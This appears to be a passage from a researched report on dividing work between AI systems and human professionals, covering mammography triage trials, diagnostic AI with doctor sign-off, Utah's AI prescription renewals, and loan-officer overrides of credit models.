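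Many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A better treatment plan for a cold can hardly change the outcome. The benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear, for example when an alert leads to treatment for anaemia or high blood pressure.

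A less favourable explanation is that the AI improved the notes more than the care. The trial found no significant improvement in any of the several common tasks it examined separately, including antibiotic use, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed real gains. But if officers were treating patients much better, these comparisons should probably have shown some sign of it.

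Low compliance with the alerts could explain both results, because officers who only partly follow the advice may write a better plan without changing the treatment that matters. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas the 2025 study found clear reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors only after Penda began coaching and ranking its clinicians.

The control arm may also have performed unusually well. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and officers in the two arms shared clinics and could pick up habits from each other. Many in the control arm had probably used the earlier, button-based version. The same alerts might therefore achieve more in clinics with weaker supervision, provided someone persuades the staff to act on them.

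## Which cases or steps can be handed to the AI?

The strongest evidence for handing work to an AI comes from breast screening, where software can choose which mammograms need a second radiologist. In a large Swedish trial, this cut the number of readings by 44%, with no sign that more cancers went undetected. There is much less evidence for letting an AI decide cases without human review or draft decisions for a professional to approve.

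A hospital can divide the work by case, with the AI handling the easy scans and radiologists handling the rest. It can also divide the work by step, so that the AI might interview every patient and draft a treatment plan, which a doctor then reviews and approves (called sign-off).

### The MASAI mammography trial

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists doing this work interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The MASAI trial tested triage, in which an AI's risk score determines how much human attention each scan gets.

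*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women who joined the trial in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram. For the other half, a commercial AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

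If 100 of every 1,000 scans score 10, radiologists do 900 single readings and 200 double ones. That is 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a cut of 45%. In general, if a share *d* of scans gets two readings,

share of readings saved = (1 − *d*) / 2.

The saving cannot exceed 50%, because someone still reads every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an actual saving of 44.2% and gives the detection rates in the first row below.

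| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some were already visible on the mammogram, and others grew afterwards. The researchers decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening narrowly met this standard. That range includes an increase of up to 18%, so the trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline.

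The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Judging by the published rates, radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers than those without it, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused any harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up would help show how many there were of each kind. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48).

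### Was it the triage or the marks?

MASAI combined triage with marks on the images, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. The triage must account for the fall in readings. The marks probably explain much of the increase in detection, because removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers.

Studies that tested triage and detection support separately suggest that a breast screening programme using AI only for triage should expect to save work but not necessarily to find more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Balta and colleagues of what would happen if one radiologist instead of two read the scans that the AI had scored from 1 to 7. The workload would have fallen by 32.6%, and the single reader would have missed none of the cancers that double reading had found. The AI-STREAM study tested detection support without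 triage in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection in that study rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in how many women the radiologists recalled for further tests.

Results from routine screening also look good. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens after Denmark's programme introduced AI, while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

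ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, went further than MASAI by testing the AI as a replacement for a radiologist. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and so did the AI alone (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans the AI flagged went to a conference of radiologists, so radiologists still decided which women to recall even when the AI read the scans alone.

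### When should the AI decide alone?

In principle, an AI should decide a case when its expected loss is lower than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the person's time:

*L*(AI) < *L*(person) + *c*.

The expected loss is the chance of each possible error multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose any wrong answer costs £1,000 and a doctor's time costs £20 per case.

| | AI's error rate | Doctor's error rate | AI's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss plus time | Who should decide |
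|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1% | 2% | £10 | £40 | AI |
| Case B | 3% | 2% | £30 | £40 | AI |
| Case C | 10% | 4% | £100 | £60 | Doctor |

In Case B the AI should decide, even though the doctor is more accurate, because the doctor's time costs £20 and the extra accuracy is worth only £10. If a wrong answer cost £10,000, the AI's expected loss would be £300 and the doctor's would be £220 including time, so the doctor should decide. The cost of the doctor's time matters less when an error does more harm.

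The rule needs an estimate of how often the AI is wrong on similar cases, so its confidence scores have to be calibrated. It also needs the same estimate for the doctor, which is harder to get. A hospital may know how accurate its radiologists are overall but not how accurate they are on, say, mammograms that show dense tissue and a faint shadow. A common shortcut is to pass a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence score is low. That wastes the doctor's time if the doctor finds the same cases just as hard, and it misses cases in which the AI gives a wrong answer with a high score and a doctor would have given the right one.

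CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, dealt with this problem by learning from past cases. It compared the AI's score and the clinicians' decision with the true diagnosis in each case to find the range of scores in which clinicians had done better than the AI, then passed new cases in that range to clinicians. On past British mammograms, it gave 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In response, Gilbert (2023) wrote in *Balancing human and AI roles in clinical imaging* that combining AI with human expertise could be the best way to improve accuracy while keeping a safety net.

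The test of CoDoC assumed that radiologists would make the same decisions as they had when they read every scan. If they saw only difficult cases, they might read more carefully or raise more false alarms. MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD have since tested related designs on women attending screening, but neither let the AI clear a scan that no radiologist had seen, so neither is a full test of deferral.

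### What happens when the patients change?

A deferral rule can become unsafe when the mix of patients changes, even if the AI's error rates stay the same. Suppose an AI clears 90% of healthy patients and wrongly clears 5% of those with a disease. If 1% of patients have the disease, about one in 1,800 of the patients it clears will have it. If 5% of patients have the disease, about one in 340 will. A threshold that was acceptable in a screening programme may be too risky in a clinic for people with symptoms.

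The AI may also become less accurate, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. If its confidence scores stay high, the rule will keep sending it the same share of cases. Doctors who might have noticed the problem will not see those cases, and some patients whose disease the AI missed may not return for years. A hospital that lets an AI decide alone should therefore have doctors check a random sample of its decisions, including those it was confident about.

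### The argument for separate roles

In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol argued that radiologists and AI should have clearly separate roles. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, radiologists were bad at combining the AI's evidence with their own.

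Rajpurkar and Topol propose three ways to divide work between radiologists and AI. In the AI-first model, the AI does preparatory work, such as summarising the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the scan. (This differs from the AI-first assistance described earlier.) In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the scan, then the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In case allocation, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest. A hospital could also switch between models, for instance using AI-first for chest X-rays at night and doctor-first when teaching trainees.

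One objection to dividing scans between radiologists and AI is that it discards useful information. A hospital could instead have the radiologist and the AI read each scan independently and let software combine their answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their statistical formula. Radiologists would then not have to weigh the AI's evidence themselves, but they would save no reading time.

Clinicians working with AI have also succeeded in some tasks where they can easily check the AI's marks, such as colonoscopy. Radiologists in the MASAI trial also used marks of this kind.

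Doctors still have to trust the AI when the two have separate roles. A radiologist who reads an AI's summary of a patient's history relies on it to include whatever matters. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test their models for dividing the work, measuring accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Their argument seems strongest for case allocation where the AI is reliably better on cases that can be identified in advance, and weakest where a doctor can check its suggestions at a glance.

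### AMIE: the AI interviews, the doctor approves

Google has tested dividing the steps of a consultation between its diagnostic system, AMIE, and a doctor. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a version of AMIE interviewed patients by text but left all individual medical advice to a doctor. One part of the system asked the questions, and another checked each of the first part's replies and rewrote any that contained a diagnosis or a recommendation. A third then wrote a medical note and drafted a message to the patient.

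The doctor reviewed the case in a "clinician cockpit", which showed the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor could edit the note and the message, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Doctors could do this at any time after the interview. Other systems need a doctor available throughout. Vedadi and colleagues report that a general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, the telehealth company Alan's chatbot, within 15 minutes. Google Research reports that a physician watched each chat live, ready to intervene, when AMIE interviewed real patients before urgent care appointments.

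The study used 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. For comparison, early-career primary care doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same patients under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
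|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Reviewing AMIE's cases took doctors about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, caution that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, because they had no training in this way of working and doctors in particular are not used to withholding advice during a consultation.

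According to the independent physicians, the reviewing doctors' edits to AMIE's notes improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When a draft is usually right, a reviewer has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones. The independent physicians also judged the reviewing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, most often faulting how the doctor had edited the notes. Some of this may reflect differences in taste, since many edits just shortened AMIE's long notes. The reviewing doctors did consistently correct details that AMIE had made up.

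### The AI co-clinician

In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced AI co-clinician, a research system that talks to patients by live video. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026), in *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*, describe the goal as "triadic care", in which an AI helps patients under their doctor's authority. One part of the system, the Talker, holds the conversation, while another, the Planner, tracks possible diagnoses and directs what the Talker asks or examines next.

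Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, compared a conversational medical AI to three primary care doctors and two other AI systems in 120 simulated consultations. The system could guide a patient through shoulder movements to find a torn tendon, and it corrected another patient's inhaler technique. It did at least as well as the doctors in 68 of 140 areas of consultation skill. But the doctors did better overall, especially at spotting warning signs of serious illness and guiding physical examinations.

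The experiment compared the AI with doctors but did not include a doctor supervising it, so it can't show whether a supervisor would have noticed the warning signs the AI missed. Google's video systems have improved since. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, August 2026) reported that AMIE had reached expert level in a randomised study of simulated video consultations. When Google announced AI co-clinician, it was planning evaluations with partners in several countries, including the United States and India, but said these collaborations were not intended for diagnosing or treating patients.

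### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing sign-off with real patients and plans to reduce it in stages. In January 2026, the state allowed the company Doctronic to use an AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

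In Doctronic's Utah pilot, the AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a treatment. It can't renew controlled substances, injectables or drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. If the AI is uncertain, it passes the request to a doctor. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check random samples. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

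In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed these cases and usually approved the renewal. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI passed a request to a doctor instead of recommending renewal, the doctor thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

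The 97% figure favors the AI because only the cases in which the first doctor hesitated got a second opinion, and a second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals the first one approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation, so they may have agreed with it more readily than independent doctors would have. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

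The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that patients who keep refilling a drug without being reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (KSL, *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*). The state refused the next day, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill.

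But a doctor's review may not solve the board's problem if the doctor is missing the same information as the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the pilot can rely on a record of the drugs a patient has collected from pharmacies. That record doesn't reliably show recent test results, a new pregnancy or kidney disease, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

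The memorandum replies that ordinary renewals are often based on little more information. Doctors covering for a colleague commonly work through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each patient, and pharmacists can often give an emergency supply based on past prescriptions alone. The memorandum also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. It recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth appointment. It also proposes dropping flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and asking about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain drugs that prevent blood clots.

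About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that there had been no serious safety incidents and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. The state has continued to expand its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the programme included pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

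Moving from full review to sampling will make rare errors much harder to find. If one renewal in 500 is dangerous, 1,000 renewals would include about two dangerous ones, and a random 10% sample would have roughly an 80% chance of missing both. Sampling can show that an AI is not making frequent mistakes, but the state will also need reports of harm from patients, pharmacists and hospitals.

### When is sign-off a real check?

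Sign-off protects patients only if the reviewer has a good chance of noticing a mistake and can act on it. Reviewers need time to do this. Doctors in the AMIE study spent about 60% as long on a review as on a full consultation, and they found the work mentally demanding. At that rate, a doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. If a clinic expected five times as many, doctors would have only a fifth of the usual time for each and would probably approve notes without reading the transcripts.

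Reviewers also need to see the evidence behind the draft. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have found a reasonable argument for the wrong conclusion, but comparing the note with the transcript could reveal the overlooked symptom.

Errors of omission are harder to catch when the AI never asked the question. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on the researchers' checklists, more than either group of clinicians, and even a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them. But if the AI doesn't ask about a symptom and the patient doesn't mention it, the symptom appears in neither the transcript nor the note. A draft that looks complete may then discourage the doctor from considering what is missing. The same problem applies in Utah, where the reviewing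 doctors judged whether renewals were appropriate given the information the AI had gathered.

A better draft would list the important questions the AI did not ask and the records it could not obtain. Before opening the AI's note, the reviewer could also write down what they would want to know about a patient with this complaint. Another option is for the reviewer to talk to the patient. At K Health, a virtual clinic that Vedadi and colleagues describe, a chatbot does the first interview, but clinicians then speak to patients and can ask whatever it missed. Speaking to patients saves less time than approving a finished message.

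Penda Health's alerts reverse the roles, with the AI checking the clinician's work. This arrangement is better suited to catching errors of omission, because software can compare every visit with a long checklist without getting tired, but it saves the clinician no work.

Finally, reviewers have to be free to refuse approval. In interviews, doctors in the AMIE study said the cockpit gave them too little flexibility to contact patients directly or move them to more urgent care. If they could have asked the patient a quick question, some of the 93% of messages they approved might have had a different outcome. Refusing also has to be about as easy as approving, since a tired doctor will tend to choose whichever takes less work.

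Agreement targets can also pressure reviewers to approve cases they doubt. Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs in Utah, needs doctors to agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases before it can stop having them review each prescription in advance, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements. In the Doctronic pilot, doctors agreed with the AI's recommended renewals only 91% of the time, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that they agreed with each other about as often. If Legion's reviewers differ as much, even an AI as good as a doctor would fail unless the reviewers approved renewals they had doubts about. A fairer test would have independent doctors decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer, and then compare how often the AI disagrees with them to how often they disagree with each other.

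## How do lenders combine credit models with human judgement?

Lenders commonly have a credit model approve the safest applicants and refuse the riskiest, while a loan officer reviews the rest and can override the model. In field studies, officers have improved on models when they had information about a borrower that the model lacked. They have done worse than software on complicated loans, and the evidence on whether they make lending fairer is mixed.

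### Where should a lender draw the line?

Suppose a lender gains *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on one that ends in default. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*,

which is above zero when

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If a lender gains £300 on a repaid loan and loses £2,700 on a default, the limit on default risk is 300/3,000, or 10%, because one default cancels out the profit on nine repaid loans. If a cap on interest rates cut the gain to £200, the limit would fall to about 7%, and the lender would have to refuse some applicants it used to accept.

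A lender might involve an officer instead of applying this limit to everyone because a phone call or a document may change the probability. Bayes' rule gives the strength of new evidence needed to reverse the model's decision.

| Model's default probability | Model's decision | Evidence needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | 5.4 times as common among borrowers who default |
| 8% | Approve | 1.3 times as common among borrowers who default |
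| 14% | Refuse | 1.5 times as common among borrowers who repay |
| 40% | Refuse | 6 times as common among borrowers who repay |

When a model estimates a default risk of 2% or 40%, a loan officer will seldom find evidence strong enough to change the decision, so it makes sense to automate those cases. Near the approval cutoff, fairly weak evidence is enough to change the decision.

For example, a model might give a café owner a 14% probability of default because her takings have fallen for three months. The officer calls and learns that roadworks had closed the street and have now finished. If an explanation like that is twice as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default, the probability falls to about 7.5%, and an expected loss of £120 becomes an expected gain of about £75. But the override is justified only if the information is new to the model. An officer who approves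 the loan because the owner has always paid her bills on time is probably double-counting information the model already used.

Lenders can judge overrides by the same limit. Approving applicants the model would refuse is justified only if at least nine in ten of them repay. Refusing applicants the model would approve is justified only if more than one in ten would have defaulted, which is hard to check because refused applicants leave no repayment record. Lenders often require officers to record a reason for each override, and can later see which reasons were recorded for loans that performed well.

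### Letting lenders adjust the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders were suppliers offering trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The company Credit2B used a neural network trained on payment records and other data to give them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Many lenders needed Credit2B's report to get credit approved internally, which made it awkward to depart from the recommendation.

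At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider, initially set to the recommended limit. Moving it changed the limit on the report. Their instructions were to use it if they had private information about a customer. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

The gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18% more among lenders with the slider, but the total amount they lent did not change. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases. Over the next two months, their payment defaults fell 13% more than those of lenders without the slider. A default here meant an overdue payment, so this figure mostly reflects late payments rather than lost money, although fewer of their loans also went to collection agencies.

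The improvement came mainly from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The extra freedom made no detectable difference for public companies, or for private ones that used social media. This pattern fits the idea that lenders contribute private information, because the model had little data on the obscure companies, while their suppliers dealt with them regularly.

Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider worsened payment performance. Lenders with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. An effect that large after two months should be treated with caution. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), describes the slider's effects as stronger in competitive markets, so the finding about competition is less clear than the one about obscure companies.

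The experiment also compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. Even before it began, the amounts lent differed from the recommendations by 62% on average. The researchers did not register their choice of subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### An AI recommendation and a half-hour interview

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. The company relied on loan officers until 2020 and then on AI alone. It brought officers back in mid-2023, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates prevented it from charging risky borrowers enough to cover the risk.

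The AI now analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and must record the reasons for it and any new information.

The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers had approved in 2024, and estimated what the company would have earned by following the AI.

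| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

Officers raised profit by about 9% on average, but reduced it on about 43% of loans. Notes that covered things like the outlook for the business, support from the borrower's family or the explanation for a lawsuit were associated with extra profit of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount borrowed.

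Conflicts of interest had a larger effect, reducing profit by roughly 0.6% to 1% of the amount borrowed. Officers added less value when the borrower came from their home town, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and were under pressure to catch up. They also added less during the busiest hours of the day, and when they asked for financial data that the AI had already processed.

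In July 2024, the company began explicitly including the quality of approved loans in officers' performance reviews. After that, conflicts of interest did less harm and private information became more valuable, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more harm. Better incentives may therefore fix officers' motives without reducing their tiredness.

The profit comparison depends on an assumption that favours officers. Chen and colleagues assumed that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms, and would have borrowed in proportion to the credit limit. Because very few borrowers failed to repay the principal, lending them more almost always looks profitable. Officers also granted 27% more credit to earn 9% more profit. If the company had been short of money to lend, it might have done better by making more loans on the AI's terms.

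### Are people better at the hard cases?

Lenders usually assume that people should handle the cases that are difficult for the model. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of consumer lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a large car lender in which automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, human underwriters did much worse, while the software's performance stayed fairly stable.

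The software's advantage was also larger at the thresholds where underwriters had the most reason to put their own interests first. According to Chen and colleagues, car-loan underwriters have an incentive to win customers by setting prices too low. Some of the gain from automation may therefore come from removing that incentive rather than from better predictions.

These results are compatible with those from trade credit. The car-loan experiment compared software with people, whereas the slider experiment gave people more room to adjust a model's output. A supplier who hears from a customer every month also probably has more private information than someone reading a car-loan application. Software is suited to complicated files with plenty of data, even though everyone may find them difficult. An officer's time is better spent on simple files with little data, because a conversation can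 add a lot to them. Lenders should therefore choose cases for review based on what an officer could find out, as well as how close the applicant is to the limit.

A model can also help officers decide what to ask. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022), Liu found that a machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at using financial data. Officers concentrated on a few conspicuous signals, such as a sudden jump in cash flow. But they used these red flags to decide where to look for information the data did not contain, which people are better at finding.

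### Can explanations help officers override at the right time?

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain depended on the conditions.

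In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the algorithm was already very accurate and evaluators improved decisions by correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. The most useful overrides came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or didn't fit the case. For example, a model might recommend a loan even though most of the main factors it listed were warning signs. Showing evaluators the reasons did not make them disagree much more often, but it helped them choose better when to disagree.

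In *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), two of the same researchers, Lu and Zhang, reported a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information about the applicant or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. Having both seems to have made them reconsider details they had overlooked, some of which pointed to the machine's mistakes.

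This result is better than those of most medical experiments on explanations, possibly because the explanations for a loan model's output are facts such as income or past repayments, which an evaluator can compare with the rest of the file.

Experiments with lay people are less encouraging. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study of lending decisions with 121 online participants. Over-reliance averaged 62.0% when the AI gave no explanation, 62.5% when it showed which features had influenced it, and 70.9% when it gave predicted outcomes as explanations. With only about 40 people in each group, the 9-point increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign that either kind of explanation reduced over-reliance.

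Many laboratory studies also leave out the main reason for having a loan officer, which is to gather private information about applicants. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) both used a public set of loan applications with eleven features each, and participants couldn't call the applicant or ask for a document. These studies can show how people respond to an AI's reasoning, but not how much private information improves lending decisions.

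### Do human overseers correct discriminatory advice?

Regulators often rely on human oversight to guard against biased software. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this safeguard with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half in banking and half in human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

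Each "loan" was the equivalent of €4.30. Earlier, 528 members of the public had each received this amount, which was then tripled, and had decided how much to send back to the lender. In the summer of 2023, the bankers chose whom to lend to in each of 12 pairs of these people. Their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The human resources staff instead chose whom to hire for a task that involved adding up numbers.

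The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to decide alone, with a "generic" AI or with a "fair" one. The generic AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The fair AI used only age, education, income and an interview score. The researchers showed participants how their AI had graded each characteristic and told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

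| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, even though they had been warned about it. But even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still had enough influence to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

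People still acted on their own preferences when they used the fair AI. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones, and these preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as with no AI. The model did not receive applicants' nationality, but people could still see it on the screen. A lender that wants reviewers to disregard a characteristic could hide it from them as well as from the model.

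The 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Participants also had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, because most would have earned more by always following either AI. A real lender creates the same conflict if it rewards staff for profit but expects them to give up some of it for fairness. However, the stakes were only a few euros, and participants could not question the applicants, so the experiment offers little evidence about what a loan officer might learn from an interview.

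### Does human review make lending fairer?

One reason for human review is that models can themselves be unfair. Liu and Liang found that women generally defaulted no more often than men with the same credit score, and sometimes less (described in Gies College of Business, 2025). The scores therefore overstated the risk of lending to women. Suppose a model gives a group of women a 12% probability of default when the true figure is 8%. A lender using the 10% limit above would refuse them all, although each loan would bring an expected profit of £60.

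Human review has reduced some unfair outcomes. Arizona State University reports that in Wang and colleagues' experiment, human involvement reduced refusals of people who would have repaid, with no significant increase in risky approvals. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, having both extensive information and explanations also narrowed the gap between men and women.

People may also object to discrimination when they can see it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They were more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-white. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They were less inclined to avoid explanations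 that seemed purely financial, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination they were profiting from.

Loan officers can also introduce unfairness. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* found that busy officers put less effort into reviewing applicants of lower socioeconomic status and rejected them more often. When their workload increased, officers became quicker to reject these applicants and to accept very well-off ones. A review step meant to give borderline applicants a second chance could therefore harm poorer applicants if the lender has too few staff.

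Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–Algorithmic Bias* that evaluators at a microlending platform favoured women, partly from preference and partly because of their beliefs about how reliably women repay. If a lender assumes its staff are biased against women when they actually favour them, its attempts to correct the bias could make it worse.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of unfairness as one problem. A loan officer can correct a mistake about an individual, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. But if a model overstates the risk for women by four percentage points, only an audit of many loans is likely to reveal it, as with the biased medical models. The remedy then is to fix the model rather than rely on officers' overrides.

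Overrides need a similar check. A lender could take applicants to whom the model gave a default probability of 12% to 15% and compare how often officers approved men and women. If officers approved 30% of the men and 15% of the women, the recorded reasons might show a legitimate difference, such as more men supplying new evidence of income. They might also show that officers had asked men for that evidence more often than they asked women.

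## How do fraud investigators and investment analysts work with AI?

Fraud analysts usually see only the transactions that a model can neither clear nor block with confidence. In the more realistic of two experiments with working analysts, the model's score made them faster but did not significantly reduce the retailer's losses. Explanations of the score slowed them down. Investment analysts have more freedom in how they use AI. It seems to help them write fuller reports, but there is conflicting evidence on whether it makes their forecasts more accurate.

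### How does a transaction reach an analyst?

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the queue at a large online retailer. A model gives every card payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system normally approves sales automatically if they score below 500 (82.1% of transactions) and rejects them if they score above 617 (3.2%). A fraud analyst reviews the transactions in between, along with some others that the retailer's own rules pick out.

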